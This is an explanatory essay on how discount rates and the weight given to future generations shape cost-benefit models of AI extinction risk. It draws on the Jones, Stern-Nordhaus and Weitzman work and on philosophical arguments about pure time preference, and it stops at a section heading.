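# Discounting and the weight of future generations in cost-benefit models of AI catastrophe

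## What is a discount rate, and where does it enter a model of AI catastrophe?

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future good counts for less than the same good today. Finance ministries apply one to money when they judge whether a railway or a sea wall is worth building. At 5 percent a year, £100 of benefit fifty years away is worth about £9 now. Economists who study very long-term policy also apply one to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. This is more contentious, because it makes a later life count for less than an earlier one.

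Economists developed these tools to study saving, and later climate change. In the past few years, some have applied them to advanced AI. They study a gamble in which AI might make people much richer and help them live longer, but might also kill everyone. An imaginary decision-maker, the social planner, adds up everybody's welfare under each option and picks the one with the larger expected total. Most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future, so the planner's choice can depend on how much weight the future gets.

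### The gamble

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, sets out a simple model. Without AI, consumption per person grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption per person grows 10 percent a year. In the more hopeful variant, the death rate also halves, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. But launching the AI system carries a one-off risk, p, that everyone dies.

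Write W₀ for total welfare without AI and W₁ for total welfare if AI arrives and humanity survives. Extinction adds nothing, so the planner goes ahead when

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The largest risk that passes this test is the risk cutoff, p* = 1 − W₀/W₁. If a successful AI would raise total welfare by 25 percent, the cutoff is 20 percent.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk the same kind of planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. They also allow for extinction long after AI has taken over, from a danger that builds up as the economy grows. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and considers only spending on safety. Each of these analyses requires a number for total welfare, which economists compute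 using a discount rate.

### Adding up welfare over time

The standard formula for total welfare is

W = ∫ exp(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt, with t running from 0 (today) to infinity.

Here c(t) is consumption per person t years from now, which in principle includes clean air and safety as well as things people buy. The function u(c) converts a year of consumption into a year of welfare for one person, and N(t) is the number of people alive. Longer lives are counted through N(t), because if births don't change, a lower death rate means more people alive in later years. The pure rate of time preference, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Multiplying by exp(−ρt) applies this discount to each year's welfare, and the integral adds up the results over all years.

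Economists call this discounted utilitarianism. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists its assumptions: a unit of welfare counts equally whether it goes to someone thriving or someone miserable, everyone alive at a given moment consumes the same amount, and no policy under study changes the size of the population.

That last assumption fails for extinction, which changes how many people ever live, though it may do little harm when the policy is a carbon tax. Greaves points out that anyone who uses the formula to compare populations of different sizes is committed to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, however many people share it. Applying the formula to human extinction requires that commitment, which much of the older work on discounting could avoid.

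If N people each enjoy the same welfare u every year for ever, the whole future is worth Nu/ρ, or u/ρ per person, because the integral of exp(−ρt) from zero to infinity is 1/ρ. At ρ = 1 percent, the future is worth a hundred times one year's welfare. Halving ρ doubles that value, and at ρ = 0 the integral grows without limit. If the population grows at a steady rate n, the only change is that ρ − n replaces ρ, which is why some modellers leave out N(t) and account for population growth through the discount rate.

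The table shows the value of a year of welfare at three points in the future, as a fraction of the same year of welfare today. The last column shows the value of a constant flow of welfare that never ends, as a multiple of one year of welfare today.

| ρ (per year) | 10 years ahead | 50 years ahead | 200 years ahead | All years from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.819 | 1,000 |
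| 1% | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 100 |
| 3% | 0.741 | 0.223 | 0.002 | 33 |

The choice of ρ makes a modest difference over ten years and an enormous one over two hundred. The 200-year column also gives the share of a constant future's total value that lies beyond year 200. At 3 percent, that share is about a quarter of one percent, so a planner using that rate would barely distinguish between a humanity that ends in two centuries and one that lasts a million years. At 0.1 percent, the share is 82 percent. Growiec and Prettner use values of ρ from 0.2 to 5 percent, which covers both outlooks.

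### Putting a value on consumption and on life

To compare riches with survival, the planner needs a specific form for u(c). The usual choice is constant-relative-risk-aversion utility, or CRRA. In Jones's version,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At consumption level c, an extra unit is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit when γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 2.

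Jones sets the welfare of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative, so without a positive constant ū to outweigh it, the planner would prefer everyone dead. Jones calculates ū from the value of a statistical life, a figure that governments use in safety regulation.

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. Despite its misleading name, it is not a price on any particular person, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million. Official practice can change abruptly. A commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that the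 EPA, which had used about $11.7 million, has stopped counting the value of lives saved in its rules on fine particles and ozone.

Jones starts from a value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. That is roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones gives as an average American's annual consumption. More recent inputs give nearly the same ratio. The Department of Transportation's 2023 value of $13.2 million, spread over the same 40 years, is $330,000 per year, or 5.9 times annual consumption of $56,000 a person.

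With today's consumption scaled to 1 and γ = 2, a ratio of six requires ū = 7. Welfare today is then 7 − 1 = 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now. With γ = 1, welfare has no ceiling, and enough growth can make up for almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner instead set the zero point at a subsistence level of consumption, but welfare in their model also has a ceiling when γ is above 1 and none when it is 1 or less.

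This way of valuing things has two weaknesses. The first is that the value of a statistical life is based on small risks to individuals, but the AI models apply it to the death of everyone at once. Jones concedes that the planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* is indifferent between a tenth of the population dying for certain and a one-in-ten chance of extinction, while many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse. If they are right, such models set the acceptable risk too high. The second weakness is that γ alone sets the planner's aversion to risk, to inequality among people alive at the same time, and to inequality between earlier and later people. Greaves notes that a person could coherently hold quite different attitudes to each. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's taste for smooth consumption over a lifetime may be a poor guide to how cautious humanity should be about its own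 survival.

### The Ramsey rule

The rate ρ applies to welfare, but cost-benefit analysts usually discount consumption or money, which requires the consumption discount rate r instead.

To find it, suppose people give up a little consumption today in exchange for more in year t. A unit given up today costs u′(c₀) in welfare, where u′ means the welfare from one extra unit and c₀ is today's consumption. A unit gained in year t is worth exp(−ρt) u′(c(t)). Under CRRA utility u′(c) = c^(−γ). If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c(t) = c₀ exp(gt). Divide the later value by the earlier one and c₀ cancels:

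exp(−ρt) × exp(−γgt) = exp(−(ρ + γg)t)

A unit of consumption therefore loses value at the yearly rate

r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) gives an earlier form, in which a society that saves optimally lets the value of an extra unit of consumption fall at the rate r − ρ. Under CRRA utility that value falls at the rate γg, and setting the two rates equal gives the modern equation.

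The term ρ measures impatience, while γg reflects the fact that an extra pound benefits a richer person less. If ρ = 1 percent, γ = 2 and g = 2 percent, then r is 5 percent, and four of those five percentage points come from growth. A planner with no impatience (ρ = 0) would still discount consumption at 4 percent. If people were growing poorer, γg would be negative and r would be lower than ρ.

Fast growth from AI greatly widens the gap between the two rates. If ρ stays at 1 percent and γ at 2, but consumption grows at 10 percent a year, r rises to 21 percent. An extra pound of consumption ten years from now is then worth 12 pence today, compared with 61 pence at ordinary growth. A unit of welfare ten years from now is worth 0.905 of a unit today in both cases, because ρ does not depend on growth.

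Extinction takes away whole years of life, so in these models the loss should be discounted at ρ. An analyst can instead value the loss in money and discount at r, provided the money value of a year of life rises with income. With γ = 2 and 2 percent growth, people fifty years from now will consume 2.7 times as much as people do today, and a year of life will be worth about 49 times today's consumption per person, up from six. Discounted at 5 percent, that year is worth 4.0 times today's consumption per person, the same as if its welfare were discounted at ρ. An analyst who keeps the value at six and discounts at 5 percent gets 0.5, an eighth of the correct figure.

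### Three reasons to count the future less

People who say that the future should count for less may mean that time itself matters. Greaves gives the example of curing someone's headache. A positive ρ, taken strictly, means that the year of the cure matters even if the person and the pain are exactly the same.

People who discount the future may instead mean that later generations will be richer. That is a reason to leave them less money, which the term γg accounts for, but it is not a reason to care less whether they live or die. The reason also disappears if growth stops.

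A discount rate may also reflect the chance that nobody will be alive in the future. Let h be the extinction hazard, the chance per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving to year t is exp(−ht), and humanity's expected remaining lifespan is 1/h years. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of lasting another century, a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, and an expected remaining lifespan of a thousand years. Growiec and Prettner multiply each year's welfare by the chance that people are still alive. A one-off risk p, by contrast, reduces the expected welfare of every later year by the same fraction.

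Since exp(−ht) has the same shape as exp(−ρt), some economists include h in ρ. But ρ is a value judgement that a planner makes, whereas h is a fact about the world that policy may be able to change. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, would include only background risk in the discount rate, meaning risk that the choice at hand does not affect. They count any risk that the choice creates as a cost, equal to all the welfare that extinction would prevent.

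Published values of ρ often blend these reasons, so two economists can use the same value and disagree about why the future should count for less. Growiec and Prettner say that theirs may reflect short-sightedness, fear of one's own death, fear of human extinction and a concern for fairness between generations. But the 0.1 percent in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics allows only for the risk of extinction.

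## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about, and how much of it carries over to AI?

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern delivered a report on climate change to the British government that called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, of about 3 percent a year, at a cost of about 1 percent of world output. Most economists who modelled the problem favoured small cuts at first and much larger ones later. The best known of them was William Nordhaus of Yale, whose DICE model combines simple models of the economy and the climate. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman traced most of the disagreement to the consumption discount rate, r.

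Stern put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $85. Nordhaus reported in a companion review that the best carbon price in DICE for 2015 was about $35 per ton of carbon, or less than $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When he ran DICE with Stern's ρ and γ, the price rose about tenfold.

### The numbers behind the dispute

| | ρ | γ | g | r | £100 of consumption in a century is worth today | A year of welfare in a century, relative to one today |
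|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £25 | 0.90 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | £1.11 | 0.22 |
| Weitzman's guess at the usual view | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 25p | 0.14 |

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) attributes the long-term rate of 4.5 percent to Nordhaus. The growth figure in his row is the value that gives this rate when combined with his ρ and γ.

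Weitzman boils the argument down to one calculation. Suppose the world can give up 1 percent of output now to avoid losing 5 percent of output in a hundred years. Output grows at the rate g while the value of a unit shrinks at the rate r, so each pound spent brings benefits of

5 × exp(−100(r − g)).

Stern's parameters give £4.50, a clear yes. The parameters in the bottom row give about 9p, a clear no.

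By the Ramsey rule, r − g equals ρ + (γ − 1)g. Stern sets γ = 1, which makes the growth term zero, so only his tiny ρ shrinks the benefit. His γ therefore matters as much as his ρ. Changing only ρ in the bottom row to Stern's value raises the benefit from 9p to 61p, and changing only γ raises it to 68p. Spending the money makes sense only with both changes.

### Ethics or market returns?

Stern chose ρ on ethical grounds. He held that a person's welfare should count equally no matter when that person lives, apart from his small allowance for extinction. His γ of 1 implies that a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one.

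Weitzman objected that people do not behave as if they held these values. If a long-lived family faces a constant interest rate r and saves a constant share of the income its wealth can sustain, the best share to save is (r − ρ)/(γr). With ρ near zero and γ = 1, the family should save almost everything, whatever the interest rate. With ρ = 2 percent, γ = 2 and r = 6 percent, it should save a third, which is far more believable.

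This objection applies to Stern's pair of values, not to a low ρ by itself. A family with ρ = 0 and γ = 3 also saves a third of its income at a 6 percent return. Weitzman accepts that a low ρ can be reasonable if γ is high enough.

A high γ also has awkward consequences. Nordhaus treats γ as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Stern and his colleague Taylor replied that if γ is 3, it is worth taking money from a wealthy person to help someone with a fifth as much, even if more than 99 percent of it is lost on the way, and asked whether Nordhaus wanted redistribution on that scale today. Weitzman made the opposite charge against Stern, who stressed the harm to the world's poor, which calls for a high γ, but used a low γ to justify transfers from the present to a much richer future. Beard and Kaczmarek think both sides used γ to represent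 too much. In their view, γ describes how welfare depends on consumption, which is a matter of fact, and any further concern for equality between generations belongs in ρ.

Nordhaus wanted r to match the returns people actually earn on capital. The main argument is opportunity cost. At 6 percent, a pound invested today grows to about £400 in a century. A climate project that returns 2 percent would leave people a century from now with about £7, so they would be better off if the present generation invested the pound elsewhere and left them the proceeds. The other argument, made by Weitzman, is that Stern imposed a philosopher's judgement on everyone else, when economists are supposed to know the difference between their own preferences and other people's.

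But there is no single market return to match. Weitzman gives about 1 percent for US Treasury bills and about 7 percent for shares. The right choice between them depends on whether a project pays off mainly when the economy does well, as shares do, or regardless of how it does. If climate projects are halfway between, the rate for benefits a century away is 1.7 percent, close to Stern's. Weitzman also found that the standard model would need a ρ of 151 percent a year and a γ of 150 to explain both returns at once, and both values are implausibly high.

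Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, argues that many people who discuss fairness between generations misapply standard discounting, partly because they overlook problems with market information and partly because they pay too little attention to how large the damage could be. The second point matters a great deal for AI, where the changes at stake are even larger.

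### Weitzman's middle position

Weitzman thought Stern's formal analysis was weak but that his conclusion might be right. One reason is that uncertainty about the correct rate supports using a lower rate for the distant future. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1.4 percent or 6 percent. Weitzman shows that we should average the present values of a future pound, not the rates. A pound a century away is worth 25p today at the low rate and a quarter of a penny at the high one. The average is about 12p, which corresponds to a rate of about 2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent if we average the rates.

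In general, if each rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the effective rate for year t is

r(t) = −(1/t) × ln Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢt).

The effective discount rate starts at the ordinary average and falls over longer horizons towards the lowest rate that anyone thinks possible. As *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains, people with high rates give almost no weight to the distant future, so people with low rates largely determine its value. The effect takes time to build, and in this example the effective rate is still 3.2 percent at twenty years.

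Weitzman concluded that a rate of about 2 to 4 percent was defensible, which would support policies between Stern's and Nordhaus's. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids averaging. It allows any rate within the range in the literature and looks for the policy with the smallest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for the true rate would have achieved.

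His other reason was that climate policy should be less about smoothing consumption between generations and more about insuring against a small chance of ruin that ordinary savings could not make up for.

### What experts and governments use

In 2001 Weitzman published a survey of more than 2,000 economists, whose answers for r ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a median of 3 percent. Drupp and colleagues later surveyed over 200 people who had published on discounting. They asked about each component of r separately, for risk-free benefits and horizons of more than a century.

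The median recommendation for r was 2 percent and the mean 2.3 percent. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support for 2 percent among philosophers too, though there were only 29 respondents, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

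Drupp and colleagues' experts agreed much less on ρ than on r. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. A constant flow of welfare that never ends is worth 91 years of present welfare at a ρ of 1.1 percent, 200 years at 0.5 percent, and an unlimited amount at zero. Agreement on r therefore does little to help someone value human survival. Many of the experts also did not use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their r. They adjusted for uncertainty, for the rising relative value of things that markets do not sell, such as nature, and for wider ideas of fairness.

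Published climate models have tended to use a higher ρ than these experts recommend. *Meta-emulation* (2025) puts the effect at $21 per ton of carbon for the median estimate of climate damage.

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis, told US agencies from 2003 to report results at discount rates of 3 percent and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate came from returns on government bonds, and the 7 percent rate from pre-tax returns on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a main rate of 2 percent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate the 2003 version, including its 3 and 7 percent rates.

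The UK Treasury uses the Ramsey rule to set its initial discount rate. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, ρ is 1.5 percent, γ is 1 and g is 2 percent, which gives a rate of 3.5 percent. One percentage point of ρ covers catastrophes that would eliminate or drastically change a policy's benefits. The rate falls in steps after 30 years and reaches 1 percent after 300. For effects on health and life, the Green Book starts at 1.5 percent. It leaves out the growth term because a year of good health does not become less valuable to people as they get richer.

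### What fast growth does to the argument

The Treasury's distinction makes little difference to a hospital budget, but it would make a very large one under AI. In the previous section's example of 10 percent growth, with ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2, r was 21 percent. At that rate, an extra unit of consumption in twenty years is worth about 1.5 percent of a unit now, while a year of welfare, discounted only at ρ, keeps 82 percent of its weight.

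Even Stern's parameters give an r of 10.1 percent at 10 percent growth, more than twice Nordhaus's rate for climate. So both sides would heavily discount a little extra consumption in the AI future. For the same reason, the 2 percent rate that experts favour for climate policy does not carry over to an AI boom. With γ = 2 and the same growth, an r of 2 percent would require a ρ of minus 18 percent.

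The Ramsey rule is also accurate only for small changes along a given growth path. This limit hardly matters for ordinary projects, but an AI boom would change the path itself. In the version of Jones's model from the previous section with γ = 2, consumption today is 1 and welfare today is 6. After twenty years, consumption would be 1.5 with ordinary 2 percent growth and 7.4 with AI growth. The extra 5.9 units would raise that year's welfare from 6.33 to 6.87, a gain of 0.54, or 0.44 after discounting at ρ. Multiplying the 5.9 units by the discount factor for the AI path would give 0.09, about a fifth of the correct value, while using the factor for the ordinary path would give 2.2, about five times the correct value. The safe procedure is to compute welfare on each path and discount that at ρ.

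Growth lowers the value of additional consumption but slightly raises the value of being alive. With the same numbers, losing that year altogether on the AI path would reduce welfare by 6.87 units before discounting, nearly thirteen times what the extra consumption adds.

### Why matching r is not enough for extinction

Weitzman mentions three sets of parameters that all give a discount rate r of 6 percent when growth is 2 percent. They are interchangeable for a conventional climate project, whose costs and benefits are small amounts of consumption, but they imply very different values for survival.

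| ρ | γ | r at 2% growth | Value of a constant flow of welfare for ever, in years of present welfare | r at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 6% | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 6% | 100 | 26% |
| 0 | 3 | 6% | no limit | 30% |

In 2007, Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent and raised γ to about 3 so that the model still matched observed returns. The carbon price came out almost the same as in his own version. He could reasonably conclude that the ethical disagreement over ρ mattered little as long as the model fitted the market. That conclusion fails when extinction is at stake, because a market return fixes only a combination of ρ and γ, and the value of survival depends heavily on how a modeller divides that combination between them.

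Weitzman's averaging argument also becomes stronger here. Suppose a planner gives even odds to a ρ of 0.1 percent and a ρ of 2 percent. A constant, endless flow of welfare is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at the first rate and 50 at the second. The average is 525, which is the same as using a single ρ of 0.19 percent. A planner who is only half persuaded by Stern would therefore discount the long-term future at close to his rate. But this use of the argument is more doubtful than the original, because Weitzman was averaging over an unknown interest rate, while ρ is partly a moral judgement. It isn't obvious that people should average moral views as they would average forecasts.

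The opportunity-cost argument also fails for extinction, because there would be no descendants to compensate. It works for a carbon tax because richer descendants can use their inheritance to build sea walls or buy air conditioning. Weitzman had already seen a milder version of the problem in extreme warming, where he found it hard to imagine what investment could make up for a wrecked biosphere. His view of climate policy as catastrophe insurance therefore fits AI better than either Stern's or Nordhaus's main calculation.

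Weitzman's mathematics carries over less well to AI. He showed that if people must infer the odds of disaster from limited experience, the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of consumption can be infinite. This happens because the disasters in his model leave survivors with almost nothing, and the value of another unit to them rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In Jones's model, extinction leaves no survivors and sets welfare to zero, so the loss in any given year is finite. The infinite result could return if AI left people alive in extreme poverty.

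### Could interest rates settle the matter?

Nordhaus's approach has an obvious extension to AI. If investors expect AI to transform the economy, interest rates should reflect that, and a planner could discount at those rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) works out what the rates would look like.

They consider AI that pushes growth above 30 percent a year and AI that kills everyone. Either prospect gives people little reason to save, and those who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow. In both cases lenders demand more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. With ρ = 1 percent and γ = 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A constant yearly probability of extinction would raise the rate by roughly that probability.

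Chow and colleagues support the growth half of this with data on inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates over 10 to 20 years tended to precede faster growth. They find a similar link in forecasts covering 89 countries and when they use surprises in patenting to isolate changes in expected growth. This evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary speeds, so it supports the direction of the effect better than it supports a specific size, such as 31 percent.

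Chow and colleagues describe three exceptions to the theory. If growth becomes much more uncertain as well as faster on average, people may save more in case things go badly. If people care only about how much they consume relative to their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone gives them no reason to save less. If AI brings a stream of new goods worth having, extra consumption may stay valuable however rich people get. The last two exceptions would also invalidate the 21 percent example, which assumes that extra consumption loses value steadily as people get richer. Expected extinction would still raise interest rates in all three cases.

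Anyone who takes ethical weights from the market has to separate impatience from expected growth and fear of extinction, since all three can raise interest rates. A real interest rate of 31 percent could mean that investors expect a boom. In that case ρ could still be 1 percent, and a year of welfare two decades away would keep 82 percent of its weight. The same rate could also mean that investors expect no growth and a 30 percent chance each year that everyone dies. A planner who treated the whole 31 percent as impatience would give that future year a weight of only 0.2 percent, and so would spend less on preventing extinction the more investors feared it.

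Even if a planner could separate these causes, bond yields would reflect only what savers want for themselves and perhaps their families, because people who have not been born do not buy bonds. Whether that justifies giving them less weight is a moral question that the planner cannot answer from bond yields.

### The best reply on Nordhaus's side

A defender of market rates could concede all this and still make two good points, the first of which is about legitimacy. Experts' values for ρ range from zero to well above 1 percent, and the choice among them can determine whether survival is worth fifty years of present welfare or an unlimited number of years. An official who picks a value from that range on private ethical grounds, then uses it to decide how to spend public money, owes the public an explanation. What people choose when they save, buy insurance or vote is at least evidence of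 what they would accept. The experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues took a similar view, in that most wanted both ethics and market evidence to count, though they gave more weight to ethics.

The second is about timing, and it applies even to a planner who sets ρ to zero. Money that goes to AI safety this year could instead be invested and pay for more safety work later. At 5 percent a year, £1 becomes £1.63 in ten years. A research programme that would be just as useful in ten years should wait, unless doing it now saves more than the investment would earn. The market return is the right test here because we are comparing two ways of using the same money for the same end.

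The test still has to account for when the danger occurs. A 21 percent return would turn £1 into £67 over twenty years, but most of that growth would come after the launch of the AI system that made it possible. If the main risk lies in the launch itself, the money would arrive too late to reduce it.

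## Is it right to count later lives for less because they are later?

Most moral philosophers who have written about this question answer no, including many who reject utilitarianism. Andreas Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* cites John Rawls, who saw no grounds for discounting future well-being on the basis of time alone. Economists are more divided. Part of their disagreement with philosophers is only apparent, because economists usually mean discounting commodities while philosophers mean discounting well-being, as John Broome's *Discounting the Future* points out. But people who understand this difference still disagree about ρ.

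### The case for zero

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. His one exception was for uncertainty, since we are less sure how our actions will affect later people, or even that those people will exist. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

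In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) compare two lives identical except for their dates of birth. At a ρ of 2 percent, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as one that begins today. Growth can't explain the difference, since the later person is no richer. Chichilnisky and her co-authors call the difference discrimination by date of birth.

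Compounding makes the discrimination against later lives extreme over long periods. Derek Parfit used the example of radiation escaping from buried waste in *The Further Future* (1983). He wrote that at 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The figure is actually about 300 million, and it passes a billion after 425 years.) A lower rate only postpones this result. One death now outweighs a billion deaths about 2,100 years from now at 1 percent, and about 21,000 years from now at 0.1 percent.

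Parfit thought that people who accept such discount rates confuse whether predictions about the far future are less likely to be right with whether deaths in the far future matter less. These predictions often are less likely to be right. For example, doctors may well find a remedy for radiation sickness in the next four centuries, which would prevent deaths we now predict. But the chance of a remedy is no reason to count a death that still occurs for less. An analyst should therefore lower the probability of the deaths without giving each death less weight.

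Discounting by date also treats people who are alive at the same time unequally, a problem summed up in the title of Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012). At a ρ of 2 percent, the year in which a 45-year-old turns 70 has a weight of 0.61, while the year in which a 5-year-old turns 70 has a weight of 0.27. A planner who cared equally about everyone alive today could not use those weights.

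### Does zero discounting demand too much saving?

The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted that treating all generations alike was a reasonable ethical requirement. But, building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, he rejected it because of what it seemed to demand.

Koopmans showed that any ranking of endless consumption streams must contain some impatience if it is both continuous and sensitive. A ranking is continuous if tiny changes in a stream never make it jump up or down the order, and sensitive if improving one period without worsening any other always counts as an improvement.

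In Arrow's illustration, only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each unit of income it gives up produces a small extra income, α, every year forever. If later lives count equally (ρ = 0), the first generation's loss is finite, but the benefit goes to an endless line of people. For any sacrifice short of everything, a larger one would therefore be better. Arrow considered this an unacceptable strain on the people who happen to come first.

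To put numbers on it, let consumption be 1 unit a year, treat the first generation as living for one year, and let it give up a share s. The best choice satisfies

u′(1 − s) = (α/ρ) × u′(1 + αs).

With α = 2 percent and γ = 2, the results are:

| ρ | Share of income the first generation should give up |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 93% |
| 0 | as close to everything as possible |

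Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that Koopmans's theorem covers every conceivable endless stream of welfare, while humanity will certainly end. If the chance of survival falls fast enough, the expected number of people who ever live is finite. If each person's welfare also has upper and lower limits, the planner can give everyone who is born equal weight and still get a finite expected total.

That deals with the theorem but still leaves the first generation with a very large sacrifice. An extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year has the same effect in this example as a ρ of 0.1 percent, so the first generation should still give up 77 percent. Arrow anticipated this and objected to very high sacrifices as well as total ones.

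A better reply is that the example is unusual because it spreads the gains so thinly that no later person becomes noticeably richer. Extra consumption therefore never loses enough value to limit how much people should save. Ordinary investment makes later people much richer, so extra consumption is worth less to them. This is why a long-lived family with ρ = 0 and γ = 3 saves only a third of its income, and why Ramsey could find a best savings plan without any discounting.

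Discounting does not reliably prevent heavy sacrifices either. If ρ stays at 1 percent but the investment yields 20 percent a year, the first generation should still give up 74 percent of its income. Arrow's objection is to the size of the sacrifice, and a limit on how much one generation is morally required to give up would address it directly. Arrow himself appealed to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people are morally permitted to give some extra weight to their own interests. Such a limit would still count later lives at full weight, so it would not excuse a generation that failed to prevent extinction when it could have done so with little sacrifice.

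### Do we owe more to people close to us?

Mogensen's title comes from Stern, who thought only one ethical argument for a positive ρ had any merit. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers without believing strangers matter less. The next generation will be our children and the one after that our grandchildren. Our ties weaken with each generation, so perhaps we may give each one less weight than the one before. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

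Parfit objected that special ties make no difference when deciding whether to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. It may be right to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but you have a much stronger reason not to if that one person is your own child.

Parfit's other objection is stronger. He argues that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody and that only this addition disappears as the tie fades, so we should never care less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today. Mogensen uses this to test a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year over 500 years. The rate would be acceptable only to someone who valued one of us as much as 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty.

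A weight with this shape could be written

w(t) = (1 + b × exp(−kt))/(1 + b),

where b is the bonus for close kin and k is the rate at which it fades. If close kin count ten times as much as strangers, b is 9, and the weight starts at 1 but never falls below 0.1. A constant flow of welfare that lasts for ever is then worth an unlimited amount, as it is when ρ = 0. Kinship can justify favouring our grandchildren over people born in five centuries, but it cannot do what a constant ρ does to the value of human survival.

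A further difficulty is that kinship gives most people in rich countries no reason to favour either the present or the future inhabitants of poor countries over the other, because they are equally unrelated to both. Mogensen answers that humanity may have reasons as a group that none of its members has alone. For example, two parents acting together might be able to rescue exactly two of three drowning people: a child of each parent, and a stranger. Together they have most reason to rescue their own two children, though neither has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Similarly, living humanity as a whole could favour the next generation when it decides on climate policy.

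No living person is a stranger to that group, so Mogensen's test is harder to apply. But the group would presumably owe something to any outsider it met, and if so, the minimum weight still applies.

Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different argument, about sharing burdens fairly. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, with a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Rescuers in either shaft can help the injured in B, but only those in A can help the injured in A, so rescuers in A should care more about the people beside them. Similarly, they argue, present people should care more about one another, because future people cannot come back to help them.

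This point is fair for poverty or disease, which later people can also fight, but it fails for extinction, which people who would have been born afterwards cannot prevent. Beard and Kaczmarek think that discounting does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction and makes survival more important relative to other long-term projects. They are right about other long-term projects. But a ρ of 2 percent reduces the value of survival from an unlimited number of years to fifty, which can easily reverse the choice when the alternative is a benefit to people now, such as an early cure for a disease.

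### Should governments discount because their citizens do?

Despite his verdict on the ethics, Ramsey kept a discount rate in part of his theory. Beard and Kaczmarek explain this partly by the need to account for people's actual preferences when applying the theory to a society. His private outlook was also less strict than his famous sentence suggests. He once wrote that his picture of the world was drawn in perspective, in time as well as space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value.

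Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that impatience about one's own life is no evidence about how to treat other people. Someone who spends their savings early bears the loss later, whereas a government that makes the same choice between generations passes the loss to people who had no vote. Voters' preferences do limit what a democratic government can get done, and officials should take that limit seriously, but those preferences don't measure what a later life is worth.

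### Three ways to care less about the far future

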